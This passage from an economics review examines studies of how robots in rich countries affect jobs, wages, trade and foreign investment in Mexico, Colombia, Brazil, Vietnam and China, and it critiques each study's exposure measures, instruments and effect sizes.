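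Manufacturing employment fell where robots could replace many of the jobs. In areas where the share of replaceable jobs was twice the average, an extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered the manufacturing employment share by 0.31 percentage points. Where fewer than about a fifth of jobs were replaceable, the same estimates imply that manufacturing employment rose. Total wage employment did not fall, even in the areas with the largest manufacturing losses.

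| | Faber | Artuc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of robot growth | 1990–2015, in two periods | 2004–2014 |
| Years of employment change | 1990–2015, in two periods | 2000–2015 |
| Weight given to each industry | Maquiladora jobs in 1990, relative to all jobs in the zone | Share of the area's exports to the United States in 2004 |
| American reliance on Mexican goods | Part of the measure | Not part of the measure |
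| Instrument for American robots | Robots in nine European countries, and offshoring to all countries | Robots in a group of European countries |
| Effect of American robots on employment | −0.58 points per robot per 1,000 workers, per decade | None found |

The period studied explains little of the disagreement. Faber found an effect between 2000 and 2015, the same years over which Artuc and colleagues measured employment. However, Artuc and colleagues left out robots installed before 2004, and by then robots and Chinese competition may already have changed what each area exported. The two studies' instruments are also similar, since both rely on European robots.

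The exposure measures differ far more. For example, two towns might both export only car parts, with 30 percent of workers making them in the first town and 1 percent in the second. The World Bank study by Artuc and colleagues weights industries by their share of a town's exports, so it gives both towns the same exposure. Faber's measure gives the first town 30 times as much. If each town loses a tenth of its export jobs to robots, total employment falls by 3 percent in the first and 0.1 percent in the second. The World Bank measure suits a study of export growth, because exports fall by the same percentage in both towns, but it is a poor fit for a study of total employment because it doesn't separate the few towns that depend on exports from the many that barely export.

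Artuc and colleagues offer another explanation, that their sample was too small. They would have needed about 1,000 more areas to detect an effect as large as the one they found for robots in Mexico itself, which was less than a tenth of a percentage point per robot. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, they could probably have detected an effect about 30 percent larger than that with the sample they had. Faber's effect is far larger still, so sample size is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

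The two papers also disagree about Mexico's own robots. Faber found no clear effect on employment, while Artuc and colleagues found that these robots reduced wage employment and pushed people into informal work. The same industries bought robots in both countries, so areas highly exposed to one country's robots are often highly exposed to the other's, and the results depend on how each paper separates the two. Faber's measure is the better one for jobs, and towns that depended on export plants probably did lose jobs. The figure of 270,000 is less certain because it depends on much more than the choice of measure.

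### Colombia and Brazil

*U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* studied Colombia, which had only 124 robots of its own in 2016, so domestic robots were unlikely to distort the results. It used social security records of about 9.5 million workers from 2011 to 2016. It measured local exposure by multiplying the number of American robots per 1,000 workers in an industry by that industry's share of local employment in 2008. If exposure in Apartadó, one of the least exposed areas, had risen to the level of Magangué, one of the most exposed, a worker's chance of formal employment would have fallen by 0.2 percent and wages by 1.8 percent. Using European robots as an instrument made the estimated effects about a fifth smaller. The effects were larger in places that had exported more to the United States.

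When the researchers added up exposure across all industries in an area, however, they found no significant effect on its total employment or wages. Robots seem to have harmed workers in particular industries, but perhaps those industries employed too few people for the harm to show up in the area's totals. The records also leave out informal workers, so they don't show whether someone who lost a registered job found an unregistered one or no job at all.

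In the newest version of this work, *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025) tracked 2.9 million Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016. They compared workers who started in industries where robot use grew a lot in the United States with those who started in other industries. Moving from the 15th to the 85th percentile of exposure lowered a worker's total earnings over the period by 1.4 percent, but did not reduce the number of years in which the worker had earnings.

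The two versions contradict each other on job losses. In the 2021 version, American robots appeared to increase dismissals and other separations in Colombia, while in the 2025 version, exposed workers left their jobs less often than others. The versions' research designs differ, but the evidence that Colombians lost jobs, rather than just earned less, is weak.

The trade results are also puzzling. Kugler and colleagues found that American robots reduced Colombia's exports to the United States mainly in farming and mining, where few American robots work. Something else may have cut those exports, such as the boom in American oil production, since crude oil was one of Colombia's main exports to the United States.

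In *Does automation lead to de-industrialization in emerging economies?*, Stemmler (2019) compared local labour markets in Brazil that began with different mixes of industries. Foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment by cutting exports of finished goods, while mining gained jobs because foreign factories bought more raw materials. Baur, Flach and Gourevich (2022) found a similar pattern in firm records from four Latin American countries. Robots in rich countries reduced these countries' exports in the industries that used them and raised exports of goods elsewhere in the supply chain.

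### Estimates across many countries

Comparisons between countries cover more of the world, but they make it harder to separate the effects of robots from those of other changes. *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers* (Krenz, Prettner and Strulik, 2020) measures reshoring in 43 countries and nine manufacturing industries, using national accounts of what industries buy from one another. It counts reshoring as a shift in an industry's purchases of inputs from foreign suppliers to domestic ones.

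In an early version of their study, Krenz and colleagues found that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5 percent more reshoring. In a later version, they used robots in countries with a similar industrial structure as an instrument and estimated the effect at 2.5 percent. These are percentages of existing reshoring, which may be small, so they cannot be converted into numbers of jobs lost in Mexico or Vietnam. The study also found that reshoring was associated with higher wages and employment for highly skilled workers at home, but not for low-skilled ones, so machine operators' jobs lost in exporting countries do not usually reappear in the rich country.

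*Robots Worldwide* (Carbonero, Ernst and Weber, 2020) reports a much larger effect. It combines robot counts with employment and trade data for 41 countries and 15 industries, and estimates that robots in rich countries lowered employment in emerging economies by 8 percent between 2005 and 2014. An earlier version put the loss at 5 percent.

An average loss of 8 percent is hard to reconcile with the local evidence. Mexico had 25.7 million employees in 2014, according to their data. An 8 percent loss among only half of them would be about 1 million jobs, nearly four times Faber's estimate, which covers a period more than twice as long. Mexico's loss should also be above the average, because it is more closely tied to American factories than most emerging economies are.

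The instrument may be part of the reason. The International Federation of Robotics sorts robots into 35 applications, such as welding and packaging. Carbonero and colleagues reasoned that as robots become able to do more things, a country's robots spread more evenly over these applications, so they used an index of this evenness as a sign of technical progress. But the index has only one value per country per year, so it cannot separate the effect of robots from that of anything else that changed there at the same time, and this decade included the financial crisis and a slump in world trade.

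*The impact of automation on labour market outcomes in emerging countries* (*The World Economy*, 2024) also reported that foreign robots reduced employment, most of all in the most exposed industries. Most of these comparisons agree on the direction of the effect in competing industries, but its size for emerging economies as a group remains unknown.

### Cars, electronics and China

Shift-share studies can look more reliable than they are. Faber's study of Mexico covers 1,805 zones but only 19 industries, and zones that make the same products do well or badly at the same time. If something other than robots hurt electronics after 2000, it would have affected every electronics zone in the country, and the large number of zones would make the estimated effect of robots look precise.

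Faber tested this by leaving out one industry's robots at a time. The employment effect remained significant each time, although it changed most when he left out electronics or cars. He also repeated the analysis using industries instead of zones, which leaves only 38 observations, and again found that employment grew more slowly in industries with high exposure. When he allowed each industry its own trend, the estimate stayed the same but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

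The car industry matters more to the results of the World Bank study. When Artuc and colleagues counted every area equally, the fall in exports was larger without the car industry than with it. When they gave more weight to the areas that export most, they no longer found a fall once they excluded cars. Their estimate for Mexico's exports as a whole therefore depends on one industry. In Colombia, where the car industry employs fewer than 1 in 500 formal workers, excluding it hardly changes the results.

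The China shock, the surge in Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, is a more serious rival explanation. It began when Faber's effect appears, and it hit electronics, an industry that also installed many robots. China harmed Mexican exporters mainly by taking their customers in the United States. To rule out this explanation, a study has to measure how much each Mexican town lost to China in the American market.

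None of the studies fully accounts for Chinese competition. Artuc and colleagues accounted for Chinese goods entering Mexico, and the 2021 Colombian study for Chinese goods entering Colombia, so both largely missed competition for American buyers. Faber included Chinese sales in the United States. Accounting for these sales, tariff cuts and computers together reduced his estimate of the effect of robots by almost a quarter, from 0.75 to 0.58 points. But he allocated Chinese competition to zones according to all their jobs in each industry, and robots according to maquiladora jobs alone. His calculation would therefore understate Chinese competition in a town whose maquiladoras lost American orders to China, and could attribute some of its effect to robots. He also controlled for each zone's dependence on maquiladoras, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

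These findings are also weak evidence about clothing. In the rich countries that Carbonero and colleagues studied, the average stock of robots rose by 5,106 in car making between 2005 and 2014 but fell by 2 in textiles. Garment exporters such as Bangladesh lost no orders to sewing robots in those years because there were hardly any, so the Mexican results don't show what would happen if such robots became common.

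### Slower offshoring and returning factories

The Mexican and Colombian estimates compare exports and jobs with what they would have been if rich countries had installed fewer robots, so they count both plants that closed and plants that never opened as losses. Faber acknowledged that his results could reflect either, and suggested that the implications are similar. They are similar for total employment, but experienced workers lose their jobs when a plant closes, while people who would have worked at a plant that never opened stay in farm or informal work.

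Most of the evidence on companies' own decisions points to slower offshoring. Artuc and colleagues summarise work by Koen De Backer and others at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD researchers found no link between robots and purchases of inputs from abroad for the period from 2000 to 2014 as a whole. But between 2010 and 2014, when robots spread fast, industries that adopted more of them increased their foreign purchases more slowly, especially if they were labour-intensive. Multinational companies did not, however, move jobs or equipment back to the countries that were automating fastest.

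Surveys in several European countries found that about 4 percent of manufacturers brought part of their production home between 2010 and 2012, while many more moved work abroad. The reasons for returning included poor quality, logistics costs and automation. One of the surveys found that firms with advanced digital production technology were more likely to bring work back, so such returns may become more common as the technology spreads.

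*Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese?*, a World Bank study (Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar, 2019), finds a similar pattern in companies' investment in new plants abroad. For more than two-thirds of the sample, automation in rich countries was associated with growing investment. In the rest, where robots were more common, the study reports early warning signs that automation might reduce investment.

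Plants that never open are also the hardest losses to measure. Faber's formula assigns no exposure to the 1,554 of 1,805 zones that had no maquiladora workers in 1990. If American robots led a company to cancel a plant in one of them, the zone still counts as unaffected, and the comparison understates the damage. The problem is worse for countries that have yet to build an export industry. If robots in Germany or the United States kept electronics assembly from reaching Ethiopia, a study that weights robots by Ethiopia's existing export jobs would find almost no exposure and so almost no loss.

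## How robots in rich countries raise demand for imported parts

Robots in rich countries can also create work for an exporting country through the scale effect, as growing factories order more parts and materials. Suppose a German carmaker installs welding robots. Each car still needs a wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through its body, and workers in Morocco assemble the harnesses by hand because cables are about as hard for a robot to handle as cloth. The carmaker used to build 100,000 cars a year, with a $200 harness in each. If the robots lower its costs and it now sells 110,000 cars, Morocco's harness sales rise from $20 million to $22 million.

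This gain disappears if robots also take over enough of the work on the harness. If the carmaker starts to do 15 percent of that work at home, Morocco sells 110,000 harnesses at $170, or $18.7 million, which is less than before. In general, if output grows by a fraction *g* and the factory stops importing a fraction *m* of the inputs for each unit, imports rise only when

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *m*) > 1.

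If the number of cars made grows by 10 percent, Morocco gains work overall as long as it loses less than about 9 percent of the work on each car. In Mexico's export towns, the losses seem to have been larger than the gains, but comparisons across many countries more often find gains larger than losses.

### A model with two stages of production

*Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018) models trade between a rich North and a poorer South. In the model, factories make parts and then turn them into finished goods, and each stage consists of many tasks. Buyers get each part and each finished good from whichever country can deliver it most cheaply.

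Robots can do only a share *K* of the tasks in an industry, and some of those suit robots better than others, so firms automate them gradually as robots get cheaper. The share of all tasks that robots do is

*K* / (1 + (*c*ᵣ / *c*ₗ)^ν)

where *c*ᵣ is the cost of having a robot do a typical task, *c*ₗ is the cost of having a worker do it, and ν shows how readily firms switch between the two when their relative cost changes.

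For industries such as cars, electronics and machinery, Artuc and colleagues set *K* at 0.5 and ν at 9. They used income per person in thousands of dollars as the wage, 39.5 in the North, and set the robot's cost at 59 so that the model matched robot use there. A robot then costs 1.49 times as much as a worker. This ratio raised to the ninth power is 37, so robots do 0.5/(1 + 37) of the tasks, or 1.3 percent.

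If the rental price of a robot halves, to 29.5, while wages stay the same, a robot costs three-quarters as much as a Northern worker. Robots then do 47 percent of the tasks, close to the limit of 50 percent, and the average cost of the industry's tasks falls by about 13 percent. In the South, where the wage is 5.7, robots still do fewer than one task in a million.

Production therefore becomes cheaper in the North but not in the South. The North starts to make some parts and finished goods that it used to import, and it sells more to the South. But it also makes more finished goods in total, so it needs more parts, many of which are still cheapest to buy from the South. The model doesn't determine whether the North's imports rise or fall overall, because that depends on how much Northern factories rely on Southern parts.

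### Trade in both directions

Artuc and colleagues studied trade between 26 OECD countries and 181 non-OECD countries from 1995 to 2015. When an industry in an OECD country had 10 percent more robots per hour worked, the country imported 6.1 percent more of that industry's goods from non-OECD countries and exported 11.8 percent more to them.

These estimates rely on an instrument that multiplies a country's initial income per person, the share of an industry's work that robots might be able to do, and the number of robots in the world. The reasoning is that cheaper robots should spread fastest where wages are high and the work is easy to automate. Without the instrument, the estimates were 1.5 percent for imports and 4.1 percent for exports.

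The trade results have changed little since. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) repeated the same figures, and the journal version (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023) again reports that robots raise imports from poorer countries, and exports to them even more.

The South can therefore sell more while its trade balance in the industry worsens. Artuc and colleagues estimate that the North's net imports fall by 5.7 percent, which is the difference between two growth rates (6.1 minus 11.8). The change in dollars thus depends on the initial levels of imports and exports. The table applies the estimates to two invented industries, in millions of dollars.

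| Trade before robots increase | South's sales to the North | South's purchases from the North | South's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 → 106.1 | 100 → 111.8 | 0 → −5.7 |
| South has a large surplus | 300 → 318.3 | 100 → 111.8 | +200 → +206.5 |

The South's trade balance worsens only if its exports are initially less than about 1.9 times its imports. A country that imports most of its machinery would run a larger machinery deficit, while a country that exports far more electronics than it imports could increase its electronics surplus.

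The estimates have a serious weakness, however, because they do not allow for what each country has long been good at. They compare a country's robot-heavy industries with its other industries in the same year, after allowing for how much each industry trades worldwide. German carmakers, which use many robots, were exporting cars and buying foreign parts long before they had any. Trade that comes from this older strength can therefore be mistaken for an effect of robots. The instrument doesn't remove the problem, because rich countries have tended to be strong in the industries whose work is easiest to automate.

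The estimates grew when Artuc and colleagues left out the car, metal, and rubber and plastics industries, so cars alone do not explain the result. The percentages are approximate for two reasons. Each pair of countries counts equally, however little it trades. The researchers also added one to every trade value before taking logarithms, because some pairs trade nothing in an industry.

The findings also don't contradict the evidence of job losses in Mexico, which belongs to the OECD and so is not one of the 181 Southern countries in these estimates.

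### Wages in the simulation

Artuc and colleagues then used the model to simulate a fall in the cost of a robot from 59 to 5. The South in the simulation is an average of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Taiwan and Turkey. As Northern factories automate, the South exports fewer finished goods in the automated industries but more parts, and its total exports rise. Its real wages and welfare also tend to rise, partly because goods from the North become cheaper. Northern wages fall at first. They recover only when robots do most of the tasks that can be automated and growing output raises demand for people to do the rest.

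Several assumptions help produce the South's gains. Everyone has a job, and workers move between industries at no cost and earn the same wage in all of them. In the model, a Mexican worker who loses a job assembling televisions can start making car parts the next day for the same pay. The simulation therefore cannot show unemployment or the lasting decline of a town that loses its main employer.

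The average also includes China and Taiwan, which make parts on a huge scale, so it could rise even if Cambodia lost. Clothing is never automated in the model, so the results do not apply to a future with good sewing robots. The South gains more when Artuc and colleagues remove trade costs and less when they double them, which suggests that higher American tariffs would reduce the benefit.

In 2018 the researchers concluded that Northern robots may raise wages and welfare in the South. In the abstract of the 2023 version, they state only that the robots affect both.

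### New plants abroad

*Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?* (de Nicola, Tan and Tang, 2026) found that when an industry has 1 percent more robots at home, it invests up to 0.8 percent more abroad. The study used announcements of new plants and expansions across 65 countries from 2003 to 2021.

The 0.8 percent estimate uses an instrument, the number of robots that the same industry has in the five countries closest in income per person. Without the instrument, the estimate is only 0.1 percent. De Nicola and colleagues conclude that this simpler estimate understates the effect of robots. This could happen if companies often buy robots when they have decided against investing abroad, because the estimate would then mix the effect of the robots with the effect of that decision.

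Errors in the robot counts would also make the simple estimate too low. But they could explain an eightfold gap on their own only if they made up almost nine-tenths of the variation in robot numbers that the estimate uses.

The instrument may be invalid, because countries with similar incomes are often strong in the same industries, and strong industries both buy robots and invest abroad. Like the trade estimates, these estimates do not account for each country's long-standing strengths. De Nicola and colleagues checked whether investment was related to the robots that similar countries would have one to four years later, and found no link. This is only mildly reassuring, because robot stocks change so slowly that the four years of figures are nearly identical, and it is hard to detect an effect of any one year in a test that includes all four. Sampling error alone leaves a range from about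 0.3 to 1.4 percent, and if the instrument is invalid, the true effect could be 0.1 percent or less.

About 70 percent of the extra investment came from more projects, and most of the rest came from more capital per job. The number of jobs per project did not clearly change. This breakdown uses the simple estimate, in which 10 percent more robots at home goes with about 0.8 percent more jobs in new projects abroad.

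The increase was in factories rather than in call centres, shops or warehouses. De Nicola and colleagues take this to mean that companies make parts abroad for their automated factories at home. But the data record what a plant does, not who buys its products, so a factory in India that makes cars for Indian drivers counts the same as one that ships gearboxes to Germany. Many of the host countries are themselves rich.

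In the simple comparison, more robots in the host country were associated with more investment there, but the instrumented estimate is too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect. De Nicola and colleagues conclude that such robots discourage investment in low-cost manufacturing, although their own estimates for manufacturing suggest the opposite.

### A point where investment turns down

The effect on investment may also change as robots accumulate. *Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese?* tested this for investment from rich countries in low- and middle-income ones between 2004 and 2015. It followed each country's industries over time, so long-standing strengths like Germany's in cars could not distort the result. On average, 10 percent more robots went with about 0.5 percent more investment projects. (The text of the study gives 5.5 percent, but that does not follow from its coefficient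 of 0.055.)

In Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar's instrumental-variable estimates, investment rises with robot density up to about 8 robots per 1,000 employees and then falls, returning at 62 robots to the level expected with none. They describe the range between 8 and 62 as one in which investment grows more slowly, and count robots as reducing investment only above 62, where just 3 percent of their observations lie. But in their estimates each additional robot above about 8 goes with less investment, and another 25 percent of the observations lie between 8 and 62.

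American manufacturing had about 32 robots per 1,000 employees in 2025, and German manufacturing about 47. If the curve still held, further automation in either country would tend to reduce investment in poorer countries.

However, the turning point is very uncertain. The estimate is 24 robots per 1,000 employees without an instrument, 8 when the instrument is robots in the two countries most similar in income, and about 4 when it is robots in the four most similar. The study also found no clear relationship before 2008. It found no downturn for the poorest countries, but they received so little investment that this is weak evidence that they are safe from one.

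### What Spanish firms did

Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, found that after Spanish manufacturers started to use robots, they became more likely to import from lower-income countries and bought more from them. The data came from a yearly survey that covered 5,840 manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Unlike industry totals, firm-level data can show whether the firms that buy robots are the ones that import more.

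The effect depended on whether a firm already bought much from these countries. Suppose a Spanish firm could save €2 a unit by having Moroccan workers do some of its tasks, but finding and supervising a supplier costs €300,000 a year. At 100,000 units a year, the saving of €200,000 doesn't cover that cost. If robots make the firm's product cheaper and its sales double, the saving rises to €400,000 and the firm starts to import. A firm with a Moroccan supplier already pays this cost, and robots may take over some of the supplier's tasks.

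The results broadly fit this account. Firms that had not yet imported much when they adopted robots started importing from lower-income countries or imported more from them. Among firms whose imports from these countries already equalled at least about 1 percent of their output, robots had no clear effect on the value of those imports. But the share of their imports that came from lower-income countries fell by about 39 percentage points, probably because the firms bought more from rich countries.

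This may help explain why the evidence from Mexico looks so different. American companies had moved a lot of assembly there before robots became common, so their robots could replace work that was already abroad. Stapleton and Webb suggest a similar explanation.

The size of their estimates is not credible, though. Their instrument is based on how closely the wording of robot patents matches the tasks in each occupation. A firm is treated as more exposed if its industry and region employed many people in the matching occupations in 1981. With this instrument, they estimate that starting to use robots multiplies a firm's output by about twelve, while a simple comparison of the same firms over time gives an increase of 10 percent. The instrument is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on imports. But imports also rise in the simple comparison, so the direction of the effect does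 not depend on the instrument.

The survey also found that, after adopting robots, Spanish firms more often reported that their main foreign affiliate sold or distributed goods, or made products similar to those they made in Spain. They did not report more affiliates that adapted or assembled Spanish parts. This looks more like expansion into foreign markets than like opening foreign plants to supply parts to the factory at home.

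### From orders to jobs

An exporting country may win more orders for parts without gaining jobs, because its factories may need fewer workers for each order. Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, separated these effects using tables that trace what each industry in each country buys from every other. They treated the number of jobs in an industry as the product of worldwide spending on finished goods, the industry's share of the value of those goods, and the number of jobs per dollar of that share.

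Suppose spending on phones rises by 20 percent and Vietnam's share of their value rises by a tenth, but its factories need 25 percent fewer workers per dollar. Employment is multiplied by 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.75, or 0.99, so Vietnam loses 1 percent of its phone-making jobs despite selling 32 percent more.

Something similar happened between 2012 and 2019. Electronics, electrical equipment and textiles were the only manufacturing industries in which changes in supply chains added many jobs. Yet total employment in these industries grew little or fell, because they needed fewer workers per dollar of spending. Inflation explains part of this decline in jobs per dollar, since higher prices raise spending even if factories make the same goods with the same workers.

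Bontadini and colleagues also looked for links between employment and nine groups of digital technology, including 3D printing and computer vision. They estimated each industry's exposure from patents and from its country's earlier spending on computer equipment. Most of these technologies had no clear relationship with total employment, often because opposing effects cancelled out. In manufacturing, for example, exposure to computer vision was associated with fewer jobs per dollar but more work from supply chains.

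These are correlations, and none of the nine groups is industrial robots. The study also measures the exposure of the supplier's own industry, not its customers'. It is a reason not to assume that growth in parts exports means growth in jobs, but it therefore does not show how many jobs foreign robots create.

### Parts and finished goods

Trade data suggest that makers of parts gain most from robots in rich countries. Artuc and colleagues found that robots raised imports of parts and materials considerably more than imports of other goods. The result held whether they used the United Nations' classification of goods or counted only products with "parts" or "components" in their descriptions.

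Richer suppliers benefited most. Imports rose most from high-income countries outside the OECD, such as Singapore, and these countries' trade balance with the automating countries did not clearly worsen. Low- and middle-income countries also sold more to the automating countries, but their purchases from them grew faster than their sales.

Studies of Brazil and of Mexico's assembly plants suggest that exporters that assemble finished goods are more likely to lose. In the comparison across 181 countries, finished goods generally still gained, but less than parts did.

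A part is also a safe export only while robots cannot make it cheaply. The Moroccan harness workers gain from automation in German car plants because cables are hard for robots to handle. If robots could make harnesses cheaply, the carmaker could produce them in Germany.

Garment exporters gain little from this demand for parts, because they sell finished clothes to retailers rather than parts to factories. If robots brought shirt sewing back to the United States, the new factories would still need Asian cloth, so Chinese textile mills could keep their orders or win more while sewing workers in Bangladesh lost their jobs.

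## What happens when exporting countries install robots themselves

Factories in some low-wage countries have bought many robots, even though a robot that does an hour's work for $5.84 would seem a poor investment where a worker costs $1. Vietnam's number of robots per manufacturing worker grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022, according to *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026). *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country* (Calì and Presidente, 2021) reports that Indonesia imported about 350 robots a year until 2009 and almost 3,000 in 2015.

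### Why factories automate where labour is cheap

The comparison of hourly costs leaves out quality. If a worker handles 60 phone modules an hour, worth $10 each, a robot that does the same work for $4.84 more an hour pays for itself if it spoils one module fewer in every 124. An hour of sewing yields only three $6 shirts, so a robot with the same extra cost would have to prevent more than a quarter of them from being rejected, and no competent factory rejects that many. This helps explain why robots have spread through Vietnam's electronics plants but hardly at all through its textile and clothing factories.

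Foreign buyers may also refuse parts that vary too much, whatever their price. Ing and Zhang (2023), in *Automation in Indonesia*, list precision and reliability among the main benefits of automation. Calì and Presidente found that plants in Indonesia that were more exposed to robots had lower costs but higher markups, the margin between price and cost. These plants also exported and imported more. Calì and Presidente interpret this as a sign that robots let the plants make better products for international supply chains.

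Foreign owners bring robots with them because a company that already runs a robot line in South Korea, for example, has the programs and engineers to copy it in Vietnam, which lowers the cost of integration. Arias and colleagues describe foreign-owned firms and exporters as the leaders of automation in Vietnam.

Rising wages also give factories a reason to install robots, but they can't explain much by themselves. The average hourly wage in Vietnam rose by 32 percent between 2014 and 2020, which would take the worker in the example only from $1 to $1.32. The motive is stronger in China, where wages are higher and the workforce is ageing, and governments add to it. Guangdong province promised to spend $150 billion on robots and automation research centres (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024, *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*). A subsidised factory may buy a robot that barely lowers its costs, and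 then workers lose tasks while the plant wins few new orders.

### Lower costs and larger orders

Suppose that robots take over 30 percent of the labour in a Vietnamese router factory and, mostly by reducing waste, let it cut its price by 4 percent. It must sell 43 percent more routers to keep all its workers. Whether it can depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If machines take over a share *s* of the labour in each unit and the price falls by a fraction *c*, employment recovers only when the elasticity is at least

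ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *c*),

which here is about 9.

Vietnamese households alone would not respond that strongly, but an exporter can also take orders from rivals abroad. The smaller its share of the world market, the more room it has to grow this way. If Vietnam makes 2 percent of the world's routers, selling 43 percent more takes less than 1 percent of the market from others. A country that already makes half the world's routers would have to take another 21 percent of the market to achieve the same increase.

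Better quality can raise a factory's sales more than a lower price, because it can win customers who would not otherwise have bought from the factory. But the rest of the economy gains less if the factory imports most of its parts, since local suppliers then get few of the extra orders.

### Jobs in Vietnam's districts

Arias and colleagues looked for these effects in 680 Vietnamese districts between 2014 and 2020. They calculated each district's shift-share exposure from its mix of industries in 2011, when Vietnam had almost no robots. Their instrument was the average number of robots per worker in the same industries in 56 other countries. They compared changes within districts and controlled for regional shocks and for differences in the districts' initial schooling, industries and labour markets.

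The researchers estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised a district's employment by 6 to 9 percent and its average wage by 2 to 4 percent. The table gives their main estimates, with and without the 1 percent of districts that had the most robots. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | All districts | Without the most exposed 1 percent |
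|---|---|---|
| Employment | (+6.2%) | +9.5% |
| Working-age population | (+5.7%) | +9.1% |
| Newcomers to the district | (+12.9%) | +14.1% |
| Average wage | (+1.7%) | +3.3% |
| Average wage in formal jobs | +2.5% | +4.7% |
| Employment, allowing for trends in 2011–2014 | (+2.8%) | +5.7% |

The employment rate, the share of working-age people with a job, did not clearly change, because the population grew almost as fast as the number of jobs. For a district that starts with 100,000 working-age people, 80,000 of them in work, the estimates for all districts imply an increase to 84,960 workers among 105,700 people, which raises the rate only from 80 to 80.4 percent. Many of the additional people were skilled migrants from other parts of the country.

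Migration makes it hard to tell how many jobs Vietnam gained overall. If 4,000 people leave jobs in a farming district of 100,000 workers for jobs in a factory district of the same size, employment growth in the two districts differs by 8 percentage points, though the country has no more jobs than before. Arias and colleagues found no sign that robots reduced employment in districts within 40 kilometres, and wages there rose, but migrants may have come from much further away. The rise in wages is better evidence of a real gain, because competition for jobs would have pushed wages down if people had moved in for reasons unrelated to work.

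People with little schooling did worst. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced formal employment among those with only primary education by about 15 percent. The losses were in routine manual work, such as operating machines, while employment of university graduates grew. A larger share of low-skilled workers in routine jobs ended up in informal work, and low-skilled people were more likely to leave the district. The surveys do not follow individuals, so the researchers infer these moves from changes in the totals.

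By these estimates, robots displaced about 66,800 low-skilled formal workers between 2018 and 2022 and created about 255,000 formal jobs for graduates. The first figure could be from 15,000 to 119,000 and the second from 39,000 to 471,000. Both compare heavily exposed districts with average ones, so they are not national totals. Wages did not rise for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. Men gained formal jobs, while women moved more into informal work and self-employment.

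### How much of Vietnam's growth came from robots

The size of the employment effect is hard to believe. In a district with 100,000 workers, one more robot per 1,000 workers means 100 more robots, and employment growth of 6.2 to 9.5 percent means 6,200 to 9,500 more workers, or 62 to 95 for each added robot.

The true ratio would be higher still, because Arias and colleagues divide the number of robots in each industry by its 1995 workforce. They put Vietnam's density in 2022 at about 8 robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers. With roughly 22,000 robots, that implies fewer than 3 million workers, yet manufacturing added 4.3 million jobs between 2010 and 2020 alone. Vietnamese factories employed more than 10 million people, so the real density was about 2 robots per 1,000 workers. The researchers report that using a different base year does not alter their findings. That may be true of the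 direction of the effects, but the size of the effect per robot has to change.

More likely, robots were added where large electronics plants opened or expanded. A new phone factory may bring 10,000 jobs and 150 robots, but the jobs would have come even with fewer robots. The instrument does not solve this problem, because the electronics industry installs many robots worldwide and was also booming in Vietnam. Multinationals had been moving production from China to Vietnam to spread their risks, and American tariffs on Chinese goods sped this up from 2018.

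Arias and colleagues tried to rule this out. They controlled for each district's trade links with China, but used figures from 2000 to 2011, long before those tariffs. They also controlled for the initial presence of foreign firms and special economic zones, which hardly changed the results. The employment effect also remained when they left out one industry at a time. But electronics and electrical equipment together account for 85 percent of the variation behind the estimates, so when they left out one, the other still dominated. The same shift of production out of China could have lifted both.

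The districts that later got the most robots were already industrialising faster than others between 2011 and 2014. When the researchers controlled for earlier trends, the estimate for all districts fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They describe the result as robust, but that description fits the estimate that excludes the most exposed districts better than the estimate for all districts.

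Company records offer some support for the export explanation. Between 2011 and 2019, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised a district's exports by about 8 percent and its imports by 10 to 14 percent. Employment in registered firms rose by only 1 percent, but Arias and colleagues point out that these records leave out informal and self-employed workers. If that explains the small rise, most of the extra jobs were outside the companies that could have bought robots. Some may have been in shops and services supported by the factories' growth, but that would make the evidence linking them to robots less direct.

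The study is therefore good evidence that robots did not stop employment from growing in Vietnam's factory districts, and that low-skilled workers did not benefit from that growth. It is weaker evidence that the robots caused the growth.

### Losses in China and Latin America

Giuntella and colleagues found the opposite in China. They followed 7,098 people who had wage jobs outside farming in 2010, with interviews every two years until 2016. They measured each city's exposure to robots by the industries its people worked in in 2000, and used robots in nine European countries as an instrument.

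They report effects for an increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between cities and years. Such an increase lowered a person's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent. Most of those who lost work became unemployed. People who kept their jobs earned 7.8 percent less an hour but worked 8 percent more hours, so their yearly earnings did not clearly change. (The researchers calculated hourly pay from the hours that people reported, so mistakes in those reports could exaggerate both changes.)

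The chance of having a job fell by 7.2 percentage points for people who had not gone beyond middle school, but did not clearly fall for those with at least three years of college. It fell by 6.9 points for people aged 45 to 59 and by about 4 points for younger people. Men lost more than women. Young people in exposed cities took more technical training, while some older workers retired early. In an earlier version of the study, from 2022, households kept up their spending by borrowing 10 percent more.

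The Chinese and Vietnamese results conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese study follows people who already had jobs, while the Vietnamese study counts all the jobs in a place. Suppose a factory dismisses 100 machine operators and hires 150 technicians from another province. Employment in the district rises by 50, but a survey that follows the original workers records 100 losses. Vietnam's low-skilled formal workers also lost jobs, so some of them probably fared much like the Chinese workers.

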